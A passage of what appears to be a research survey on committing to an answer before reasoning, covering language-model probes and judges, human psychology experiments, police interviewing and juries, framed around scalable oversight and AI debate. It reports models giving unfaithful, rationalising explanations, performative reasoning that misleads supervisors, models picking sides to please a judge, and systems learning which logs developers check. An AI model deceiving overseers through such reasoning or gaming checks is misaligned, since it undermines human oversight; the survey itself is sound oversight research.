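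Next, they altered the models' internal activity to favour the wrong answer. Some models then invented facts to support it. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other responses stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Both kinds of response resemble rationalisation, but the experiment does not fully reproduce it. The alteration continued while the model wrote, so it may have distorted the stated facts directly rather than through an early answer.

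*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two much larger models that write long reasoning before they answer. It compared a probe with a separate language model that read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the probe was still noticeably ahead on these questions, though by less than on the general-knowledge ones.

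Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model already has a confident answer but keeps writing as though it did not. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Some of the deliberation was genuine, however. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in the answer they favoured.

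A successful probe may also be detecting something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's internal activity must contain whatever word it is about to write. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and probed them just before their reasoning named a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. Just before the model wrote its conclusion, the same kind of probe identified the final answer 85.7% of the time.

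A researcher who tested only that last point might conclude that the model had already settled on an answer, when the probe was detecting the next word. This doesn't explain every case. Han and colleagues found that, with private reasoning switched on, a probe could read Qwen3-8B's final answer to general-knowledge questions much more easily than the candidate it was about to mention, which agrees with the results for DeepSeek-R1. The model, the questions and the probe all differed between the two tests, so they could not say which of these caused the different results.

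A model's explanation is most clearly dishonest when its early answer comes from a bad source. In a 2023 study described in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Turpin and colleagues used biased prompts to push models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote plausible justifications that misrepresented the reasons for their answers. The models wrote their reasoning before answering, but this did not protect them from error because the bias was already in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues found in the same year that larger models' explanations were less faithful on most tasks.

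### Model judges: verdict or reasons first

Many of the oversight experiments described earlier use a language model as the judge, which can give its verdict before or after its reasons. The evidence on the effect of this order is more divided for judging than for mathematics.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of responses with and without first writing a brief explanation. To get a finer judgment, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. When judges scored responses on a scale, they usually did better without the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one response at a time, picked the better response in a pair 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. When it compared the two responses directly, explaining first raised its accuracy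 from 68.6% to 74.2%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call *sharpening*. A judge may spread its probability over several scores before it writes anything. Once it has written one line of criticism, it puts nearly all the probability on the score that fits that criticism. Reasoning first can therefore also commit the judge to whichever line of thought it happens to write down first.

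Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar problem when they used model judges to train other models to answer medical and scientific questions. They compared judges that gave a verdict before a critique, a critique before a verdict, or a verdict alone. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. But many of the differences were small, and verdict-first judges approved more answers, both good and bad, so they caught fewer failures than critique-first judges. When overseeing a system that may be wrong in ways that are hard to see, approving a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one.

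In seven of eight settings, critiques also agreed with verdicts more often when the verdict came first. Zhang, Li and colleagues count this as better quality. But a critique written to fit a verdict would agree with it whatever the real reason for the verdict, so agreement cannot show that the critique gives that reason.

Other experiments favour reasoning first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when the explanation before the verdict was removed. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied 924 comparisons in which software forced a judge to give its verdict immediately, when it would otherwise have started by writing something else. The judge nearly always picked whichever response it was shown first, so swapping the two responses reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time. When it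 could write first, swapping reversed the verdict 47.5% of the time. Writing first thus made the verdict depend less on the order of the responses, but accuracy on these comparisons was close to chance either way.

When judges in the same experiment opened with a verdict without being told to, they went on to reason their way to the opposite verdict in 0 to 5.5% of cases, depending on the model. The rate could be this low because the first verdict was usually the one the judge would have reached by reasoning first, or because a judge rarely reconsiders a verdict once it has written one.

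A judge can also commit to its evidence before reaching a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a text, one by a language model and one by older software. The summaries carried labels that were correct, swapped or meaningless, and these labels shifted both the rankings and the explanations. In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each summary with quotations from the source, and cannot edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking.

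Tapwal and colleagues report that judges with locked notes were much less sensitive to the labels than judges that answered directly or reasoned through a list of criteria without locked notes. The labels could still affect which quotations the judge selected, and the test measured stability, not whether the judge picked the better summary. But locked notes remove one route to rationalisation, because the judge cannot change its evidence once one summary is ahead.

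### How much private reasoning helps

Private reasoning mostly removes the harm that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023, because a model that reasons first no longer has to guess. It also seems to help with later errors. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that larger Qwen3 models were as prone to self-conditioning as smaller ones, but that the effect went away in thinking mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that model judges were more accurate and less easily biased with thinking than without it. On a multilingual test, thinking raised the score from 75.57 to 84.45. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the benefit to judges shrinks as models grow, because large models already judge fairly well without thinking.

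Reasoning before answering does not stop a model from holding on to an answer it has already given. Kumaran and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons privately, and it too changed its mind less often when it could see its earlier answer. They used only 150 questions per condition and could not measure the model's confidence. Still, a system that reasons well before it commits may weigh an opponent's objection badly afterwards.

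Private reasoning also improves honesty less than it improves accuracy. On questions that were easy for DeepSeek-R1, the model had an answer almost from the start, and its deliberation mostly led up to that answer. Accuracy suffered little because the answers were usually right, but the deliberation would have misled a supervisor who read it to learn why the model gave its answer.

This matters for scalable oversight because a question can be hard for the judge and easy for the system. Boppana and colleagues found that the larger the model, the earlier a probe could read its answers to general-knowledge questions. If that holds for other subjects, a very capable system will often already have the answer when it starts its private reasoning on the questions where the judge most needs help. Its published argument will then be a defence of that answer. Such an argument can still be sound, and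 a judge who can check each step doesn't need to know when the system reached its conclusion. But if the judge can't check the steps and trusts the argument because it looks like an honest inquiry, that trust rests on a mistake about how the system reached its answer.

A developer, unlike the judge, can probe the system as it starts to reason. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes could predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. The developer would have to show, as Han and colleagues did, that the probe was not merely detecting the model's next word. Models already pick sides to suit a judge when a prompt describes one. Nobody appears to have used such a probe on a model before and after training it to win a judge's approval, which would show whether training moves that choice to the start of the private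 reasoning, where the rest of the reasoning can only justify it.

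## Experiments on people who commit before they reason further

Psychologists study how commitment affects human reasoning by comparing people who have committed to a position with similar people who haven't. In ordinary life, commitment is usually mixed with other factors. A politician who announces a position, for example, has often chosen it freely, expects to defend it, and soon does so in public. Any of these factors could make the politician's later reasoning one-sided, and an AI debater might face some of them without the others. Experimenters have partly separated them, mostly in different studies.

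### A choice in the middle of the evidence

In 2015, Bronfman and colleagues showed people two runs of numbers and asked them to estimate the overall average. On some trials, people also had to say after the first run whether the average so far was above or below a set value. After making that choice, they gave the second run less weight in their final estimates. A later paper, *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, repeated this result with numbers and found the same effect in a visual task. People had the same kind of evidence with and without the choice, so the choice itself must have caused the difference.

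Suppose the two runs are equally long and average 54 and 46, so the overall average is 50. Someone who says "above 50" after the first run and then gives the second run 30% weight instead of 50% will answer 51.6. This habit also distorts the estimate when the later evidence supports the choice. If the second run averages 58, the right answer is 56, but this person will say 55.2.

Talluri and colleagues found in 2018 that people give more weight to later evidence that agrees with their choice than to later evidence against it. A debate judge who did this would make it hard for the side that is behind to recover, even with better evidence.

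Brain scans in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* suggest that a choice affects how people use later evidence in their next judgment. The researchers found no sign that it changed how precisely the brain's sensory areas registered that evidence. They note that an undistorted record of the evidence is useful because it can keep a person from clinging to a wrong belief when more evidence arrives. But people may also fail to collect contrary evidence in the first place. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that people who control what they look at tend to favour evidence for what they already think.

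### When it is reasonable to hold on

Keeping a first answer is often the right response to new evidence. Suppose a car was equally likely to be blue or green, and three independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, say it was blue. The chance that it was blue is then about 93%. If a fourth independent and equally reliable witness says it was green, the chance falls to about 84%, so a careful person becomes less confident but still answers "blue". Researchers who only counted changed answers would wrongly classify this person as stubborn.

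Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information*, asked people which of two flickering squares was brighter. The squares stayed on the screen briefly after each answer so that people could change it. Even the earliest evidence, from before the first answer, was related to how likely people were to switch and how quickly they did. Some apparent loyalty to a decision may therefore come from the lasting influence of the evidence behind it.

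A mild confirmation bias can even be useful. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* uses simulated learners that estimate the value of several options from the rewards they receive. Earlier research with such models suggested that confirmation bias can improve an individual's decisions, and this paper extends the argument to groups. One possible reason is that rewards depend partly on luck, so a learner that reacts fully to every lower-than-expected reward will sometimes abandon the best option.

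These arguments justify giving weight to the reasons for an earlier answer, but they don't explain why people in the number task should use the second run less just because someone asked them a question after the first.

### Having to answer for an opinion

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied opinions that people expected to justify to someone else. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion, and others gave their opinion first.

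Some people in each group knew that their answers would stay anonymous. The others expected to explain their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know. They learned this before they wrote anything, whichever order they followed.

Trained readers scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer that only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. An answer from someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. An answer that explained how the writer's position depends on the circumstances scored 5. The table shows the average scores.

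| Expected listener | Thoughts written before the opinion | Thoughts written after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to face a listener whose views they didn't know, their thinking became more complex if they had not yet given an opinion, and simpler if they had. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that uncommitted people try to anticipate objections, while committed people look for reasons they were right, partly because changing their minds in front of others looks weak.

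When people expected no listener, giving an opinion before or after writing down their thoughts made no significant difference to the complexity of those thoughts. Commitment may still tilt the content of people's thinking a little, even in private. Most participants leaned liberal, and those with no listener wrote down an average of 1.75 liberal thoughts before giving an opinion and 2.26 after giving one, while the number of conservative thoughts hardly changed.

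Giving an opinion first also had an advantage, because it stopped people from adjusting their views to suit the listener. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal listener and 4.37 if they expected a conservative one. People who gave their opinion first averaged 4.71 and 4.67.

This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to side with a known listener more or less automatically. Instead, people seem to have used their thinking time to move towards the listener's position. Their confidential notes already showed the shift, as people expecting a liberal wrote about half as many conservative thoughts as people expecting a conservative. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that such shifts can be deliberate or unconscious, and that some people return to their old view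 once the audience has gone.

The experiment measured complexity, not accuracy, and a simple view can be right. The averages were also all near the bottom of the scale. But Tetlock's earlier experiments, which the 1989 paper summarises, suggest that expecting to justify a judgment can make it more accurate. People who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when predicting what others were like. Fox and Staw found the opposite in 1979 among people who were already committed. Decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

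*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to justify oneself reduces bias, has no effect, or makes it worse. Hall (2015) cites the review for its finding that having to justify oneself can both weaken and strengthen biases. A chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives examples of each. In some experiments, people who had to justify themselves gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their hypotheses. In others, they became more defensive, persisted with losing investments, or accepted plausible but faulty reasoning. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since in the 1989 experiment the same listener had opposite effects before and after people committed.

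### Learning one's side before or after reading the case

In bargaining experiments, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues assigned each person a side at random, whereas people in the 1989 experiment defended their own opinions. Later researchers assigned sides to language models in much the same way in debate and consultancy. Two people negotiated over a lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist seeking $100,000 from a car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had too. Before bargaining, each privately estimated a fair settlement and predicted how much a judge had awarded after seeing the same pages.

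In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some of the 94 participants learned their role before reading the evidence and the others learned it afterwards. Learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides' estimates by about $26,000 for a fair settlement and $25,500 for the judge's award. It also made negotiations more likely to fail. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) list these effects in *Self-Persuasion*, in a survey of similar experiments.

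All the participants had read the same evidence and had a side by the time they bargained, so the difference must have arisen because some already knew their side as they read. In the terms of AI debate, people who learned their role after reading had formed a view of the evidence before they had anything to defend.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who learned their role first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the effect on fairness judgments fell from 1.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) in the original to 0.65 in the replication, and the effect on predictions of the award fell from 0.93 to 0.39.

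In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested a remedy on 98 business students. All learned their role and read the case, and then half had to list the weaknesses in their own side's argument. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement.

| Result | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
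| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These percentages represent 9 of 26 pairs and 1 of 23, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The instructions also warned participants that people in their position are often disappointed by the judge's ruling. The warning alone probably did not produce the improvement, because Babcock and Loewenstein had found in earlier research that telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor their rate of settlement. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

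Legal experience does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving ideas of fairness among law students and lawyers representing a client. More information may not help either. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), people bargained over wages under the threat of a strike. Background information about the dispute made their judgments of fairness more one-sided, though the bias shrank after they had bargained.

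### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in people who regularly argue for assigned positions and want to win. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The competitions randomly assign each team to support or oppose a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement. Teams then have 15 minutes to prepare and may not research the topic.

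The debaters answered three kinds of question just before the debate and again after about an hour of argument. They gave the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. They estimated the chance that teams supporting the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The researchers paid debaters for accurate answers to the first two kinds of question, and carried out a randomly selected subset of the donations.

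The table shows the gap between supporters and opponents of the motion. A positive gap means each side's answers leaned towards the position it had to argue.

| Question | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Chance that supporters win in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

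The gap in donations before the debate was not statistically significant, but the other five gaps were. The 7.9-point figure comes only from the online competitions, where the gap before the debate was 6.9 points. None of the changes during the debate was statistically significant.

After the online debates, debaters could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing position, up from 2.8 beforehand, but their beliefs did not move reliably closer together. In the same competitions, about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs after the debates remained on the second day.

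The debaters knew that their sides had been assigned at random, so they had no reason to take the assignment as a sign that their side was right. Part of the explanation is that, while preparing, they thought of almost one more argument on average for their own side than for the other. By the researchers' estimate, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Debaters apparently failed to allow for how one-sided their search had been.

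More experienced debaters showed less than half the usual gap in factual beliefs but were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The competitions' adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias fairly well, so knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

The effects on facts and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average effect across all three measures was about a fifth as large as in the earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that leave more room for people to persuade themselves, and that journals may be more likely to publish large effects. The effect also varied widely between motions.

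### Expecting to argue and having argued

The debaters' beliefs had shifted before anyone spoke, and speaking for an hour did not clearly shift them further. But they had already spent 15 minutes preparing arguments, which is a silent form of arguing. The study therefore separates the effect of preparing a case from that of presenting it in public, but it doesn't isolate the effect of merely expecting to argue.

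An earlier laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele comes closer. Its 688 participants took an intelligence test, and some of them knew that they would later have to persuade others that they had done well. Knowing this raised their estimates of their own performance by 0.31 standard deviations. Expecting to persuade someone can shift beliefs before any exchange, at least when the belief is flattering.

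Expecting to argue can also broaden a person's thinking, as it did in the 1989 experiment for people who had no position yet and did not know their listener's views. The debaters expected to argue too, but they already had a side to defend.

The goal of the exchange may also matter. Bias shrank in Thompson and Loewenstein's wage negotiations but persisted through the debates. A negotiator gains by reaching an agreement, whereas a competitive debater has to argue the same side until the end. Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their results may not apply when people are seeking consensus. The debates did reduce the differences in belief that came from the debaters' political leanings, perhaps because many were arguing against those leanings.

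People may be more persuasive when they believe what they are arguing. Debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side received slightly higher scores, but the evidence was weak. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

### Does it matter whether the choice was free?

Tetlock told Beck that the defensive response to accountability goes back to older research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. In the classic 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell someone that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 for this later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people paid nothing did. People paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. According to the theory, $20 is a good enough reason to lie, but people who accept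 $1 have to find another explanation for what they said, so they come to believe it.

Later researchers varied how much choice people were given instead of how much they were paid. They asked people to write in favour of something they opposed, and either reminded them that they could refuse or told them to begin. If the theory is right, only people who feel free to refuse should change their minds much. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, but they had only ten people in each group.

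Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. In most laboratories, two groups of students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee considering the increase. A third group wrote about other policies the university might look into. Afterwards, everyone rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour).

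| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made people feel much freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference between the first two groups was 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Writing arguments for the policy raised support for it by 0.26 standard deviations compared with writing about something else, but most people who wrote them still strongly opposed it.

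Older studies may have found larger effects partly because researchers usually excluded people who refused to argue against their own view. Those people tend to hold the strongest opinions and to be the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues included them in the main analysis and excluded them in a second one, and found no effect of choice in either.

They offer two explanations for the effect of writing. Dissonance may depend on the inconsistency itself, whether or not people have a free choice, or people may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. People who wrote against their view did report more discomfort and conflict. But those who felt these most strongly ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

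The theory is still debated. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* replies to the replication with evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing, which involve much larger commitments than writing a few paragraphs.

Participants in the replication could choose whether to write, but not which side to take. The results therefore show that people can move towards an assigned position without feeling that they had volunteered to defend it. The replication did not test what happens when people choose the position themselves, as a system does in open consultancy.

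### What may carry over to AI systems

The findings apply most directly to the people who take part in AI debates. A human judge who announces a verdict halfway through may give too little weight to the rest of the debate, as people did with later information in the number task. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities after each round, which commits them less than choosing a side, but the number experiments do not show whether this avoids the problem. Human debaters may also come to believe the answers they are assigned, so a judge who looks for signs of insincerity could miss a false answer.

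It is less clear that the explanations apply to AI systems. Tetlock and colleagues attribute part of their result to people's wish not to look weak, and dissonance theory relies on discomfort. Neither that wish nor discomfort has an established counterpart in a language model. The model that Kumaran and colleagues tested also behaved only partly like people. It held on to its first choice when that choice was visible, much as people did in the number task, but it overreacted to disagreement when the choice was hidden.

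The 1989 experiment raises a problem for systems trained on a judge's verdicts. People's thinking was most complex when they reasoned before committing and did not know their listener's views. A trained system can still reason before committing, but training teaches it what the judge tends to accept. People who knew their listener's views adjusted their private notes to match, and a system that reasons privately before choosing an answer could do the same. Carro and colleagues have observed models choosing sides to suit a judge described in the prompt. People who committed before thinking did not make this adjustment, but their thinking was also simpler. Committing first would probably also lower a model's accuracy on questions that take several steps to answer.

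The bargaining experiments suggest two procedures to test on AI debaters. A debater could analyse the evidence before learning which answer it must defend, and it could list the weaknesses in its own case before the debate. Both reduced bias in people, but a debater rewarded only for winning would have a reason to list only harmless weaknesses. The business students had less reason to do so, because misjudging their case could lead to legal fees and a lower grade.

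## Evidence from interviews, investigations and juries

Police officers who interview a suspect have to decide when to reveal their evidence. A suspect who learns at the start that a witness saw them in a shop can fit that fact into an innocent story, but one who has already denied entering the shop would have to change their story. In the theory of debate, an honest debater gains in the same way from hearing a lie before choosing a reply. Psychologists have tested the idea on people who lie about mock crimes.

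### Getting the story before showing the evidence

Psychologists call the method the *strategic use of evidence*. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, describes how police trainees learned it in about three hours:

1. Before the interview, the officer goes through the case file, picks out facts that could incriminate the suspect, and plans questions about them.
2. The officer asks for a free account without mentioning any evidence.
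3. The officer asks about each fact without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, the officer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove.
4. At the end, the officer reveals the evidence.

In a first experiment on when to reveal evidence, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Others ran an innocent errand there that required them to touch the briefcase, so a witness report and fingerprints pointed to both groups. When interviewers revealed this evidence at the start, liars and truth tellers mentioned it equally often and rarely contradicted it. When interviewers held it back, liars mentioned it less often than truth tellers and contradicted it more. Other students then watched recordings of the interviews and judged who was lying.

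Hartwig and colleagues next had 82 police trainees each interview one suspect after a similar mock crime. Half of the trainees had learned the method. The table compares the trainees' results with those of experienced detectives in an earlier study, who had interviewed suspects however they liked.

| Who judged | How the interviewer used the evidence | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Detectives with 22 years' experience on average | As they chose | 56.7% |
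| Students watching recordings | Revealed it at the start | 42.9% |
| Students watching recordings | Revealed it at the end | 61.7% |
| Untrained police trainees | As they chose | 56.1% |
| Trained police trainees | Strategically | 85.4% |

The trained group's result, which Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, is remarkable because most people do little better than guessing at detecting lies. But the training taught interviewers both how to draw out contradictions and what a contradiction might mean. Unlike untrained interviewers, they tended to judge a suspect a liar when the story conflicted with the evidence. With late disclosure but no training, the students who watched the recordings were right less than two-thirds of the time.

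Later interviews with the suspects help explain why the method works. About 60% of the liars had planned a strategy beforehand, compared with 38% of the truth tellers. Innocent suspects typically decided to tell the story as it happened and trusted that their innocence would show. They did not see the briefcase as a threat, so they had no reason to avoid mentioning it.

Later versions reveal the evidence gradually. *Verbal Lie Detection* gives the example of a suspect who collected a package at a railway station. The interviewer first says only that there is information placing the suspect at the station recently, and later mentions camera footage and gives the exact place and time. At each stage a liar has to decide how much to admit without knowing how much more evidence is coming.

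The suspect can still change the story, and according to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, liars often do so when they start to suspect that the interviewer has evidence. For example, they may admit for the first time that they were in the shopping centre but still deny entering the shop that was robbed. The interviewer can then compare the two versions. The commitment in a police interview is therefore less binding than in the 2018 debate proposal, where a debater who switches answers loses. It still puts honest people at a disadvantage if they misremember and then correct the mistake, because they leave two conflicting versions just as a liar does.

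### How well the result has held up

*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) combines the experiments on this question. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and they did so more after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure. The review recommends considerable caution about the size of some of these effects because there were signs that smaller studies reported larger effects, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The review counts contradictions, not correct judgments, so it does not show that other interviewers would match the Swedish trainees' 85%.

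The method can also go wrong when the evidence is mistaken. In one experiment, suspects gave interviewers information suggesting that the evidence was wrong. Of 50 interviewers, 11 followed it up, 35 responded neutrally and 4 dismissed it. Interviewers with more experience or full interview training were less likely to follow it up. An interviewer who treats every conflict with the file as a lie has also become committed to the belief that the file is correct.

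### What the questioner has to hold back

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* calls the strategic use of evidence by far the most promising method that relies on human judgment. It adds that the method works only if the questioner already has reliable, independent information about the event. The method suits a long investigation of one suspect but is useless for screening airport passengers, about whom the officer knows nothing.

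The liar must also be unsure what that information is. Suppose half of all speakers lie, and 60% of liars but only 10% of truthful speakers contradict a fact the questioner has withheld. Out of 100 speakers, 30 liars and 5 truthful people contradict it, so a speaker who contradicts it has an 86% chance of being a liar. The other 65 speakers include 20 liars. If liars learn to guess the withheld fact and contradict it only 10% of the time, a contradiction no longer distinguishes them from truthful speakers.

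A judge in scalable oversight usually has no hidden evidence to test an answer against, because the AI system knows more about the question and can often work out what the judge knows. In the reading-comprehension experiments, for instance, the debaters had the whole story, and the judge knew nothing that could surprise them. Asking such a system to commit early still fixes its claim, but the judge needs another way to test it. Debate provides one through the opponent, who may know a fact that refutes the claim. Cross-examination provides another by questioning copies of the system that don't know which challenge is coming.

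Developers can sometimes withhold evidence from a system too. They could ask it what a program does, then run tests it has not seen, or ask which files it changed, then compare its answer with an automatic log. This would work best for questions about the system's own actions, where a record exists. Repeatedly rewarding a system for passing such checks would weaken them, because the system could learn which kinds of records developers tend to keep. The police method offers little when nobody knows any part of the answer.

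### Naming a suspect early

Investigators also commit to an answer before they have all the evidence. *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes an experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth in which people read a police file and had to say halfway through who they thought the murderer was. Almost everyone named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect appeared in the second half, but the readers still tended to favour the first.

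In O'Brien's mock file, the early suspect was a man the victim had fired. He had no alibi, and a shop assistant had hesitantly identified him as a customer in a shop near the victim's home shortly before the shooting. Later pages moved the time of the shooting by an hour, which made the sighting less relevant and weakened other people's alibis. They also showed that the victim's nephew gambled and stood to inherit half of a large fortune.

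O'Brien's 2009 research on early suspects measured what people remembered, how they read ambiguous evidence and which leads they wanted to pursue. Students who had named a suspect leaned towards that person's guilt. Those who then explained how their suspect might be innocent showed no more bias than students who had never named anyone. Naming two further suspects did not help. An argument for innocence has to address the case against the first suspect, which a list of other names can leave unanswered. Business students negotiating a lawsuit benefited from a similar exercise, in which they listed the weaknesses in their own case.

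Two further experiments by O'Brien separated the effect of naming a suspect from the effect of having to persuade someone. In the first, 123 students read the file and all named a suspect halfway through. Some expected to record an argument that other participants would rate for persuasiveness. They interpreted awkward evidence more favourably to their first theory than students with no such task, and proposed more lines of inquiry aimed at the first suspect. In the second, nobody had to name a suspect, but participants who expected to persuade others still showed the same bias, though on fewer measures.

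A reward for persuasion can therefore bias an investigation even if the investigator has never announced a conclusion. Telling participants that the experimenters would judge them on accuracy or on their method made no detectable difference in either experiment. O'Brien warns that these instructions may not have made participants feel accountable, so the null result is weak evidence that accountability has no effect.

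The file did not establish who was guilty, so these experiments measured one-sidedness, not error. Wastell and colleagues came closer to measuring error in 2012 with a virtual crime scene that had a correct culprit. Students who settled on a suspect early identified the culprit less often. But the students chose when to settle, and weaker investigators may simply decide sooner.

Professionals show some of the same tendencies. When Kerstholt and Eikelboom asked independent crime analysts to review a case, knowing the investigating team's theory still influenced the analysts' conclusions. Dutch police forces appointed devil's advocates to counter this problem after a notorious wrongful conviction. Team members said in interviews that the advocates gave sound advice but seldom changed the course of an investigation, and they could not say whether wrongful convictions had become rarer. An investigator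 can note a colleague's counterargument and carry on without thinking it through, whereas students who argued against their own suspect had to work through the argument themselves.

### Juries that vote before they talk

A jury decides after the trial has ended, so an early vote can affect which evidence the jurors discuss, but not which evidence the court hears. *The Journey vs. the Destination*, an article from the law firm Proskauer, distinguishes two styles of deliberation. In the *verdict-driven* style, jurors vote at once and work backwards from the available verdicts. In the *evidence-driven* style, they try to agree on what happened before they turn to the verdict.

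Advocates of the second style claim several benefits. *A Missouri jury is confronted with a cold case* (2011) lists more discussion of relevant evidence, fewer uncorrected factual errors, wider participation and closer attention to the judge's instructions. According to the post, when jurors vote first, deliberation turns into a contest between two camps, each trying to change the other's votes. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013) adds that each camp acquires spokespersons while other jurors fall silent.

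The evidence behind these claims is mostly observational, because juries usually choose their own procedure. If jurors vote immediately when a case looks clear and review the evidence first when it looks close, juries that vote early will discuss less evidence even if the vote itself has no effect on them. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* cites a survey by Waters and Hans that found a statistically significant but small effect of early polling. More than a third of the jurors in that survey said they would have decided differently on their own, so a unanimous verdict can hide much disagreement.

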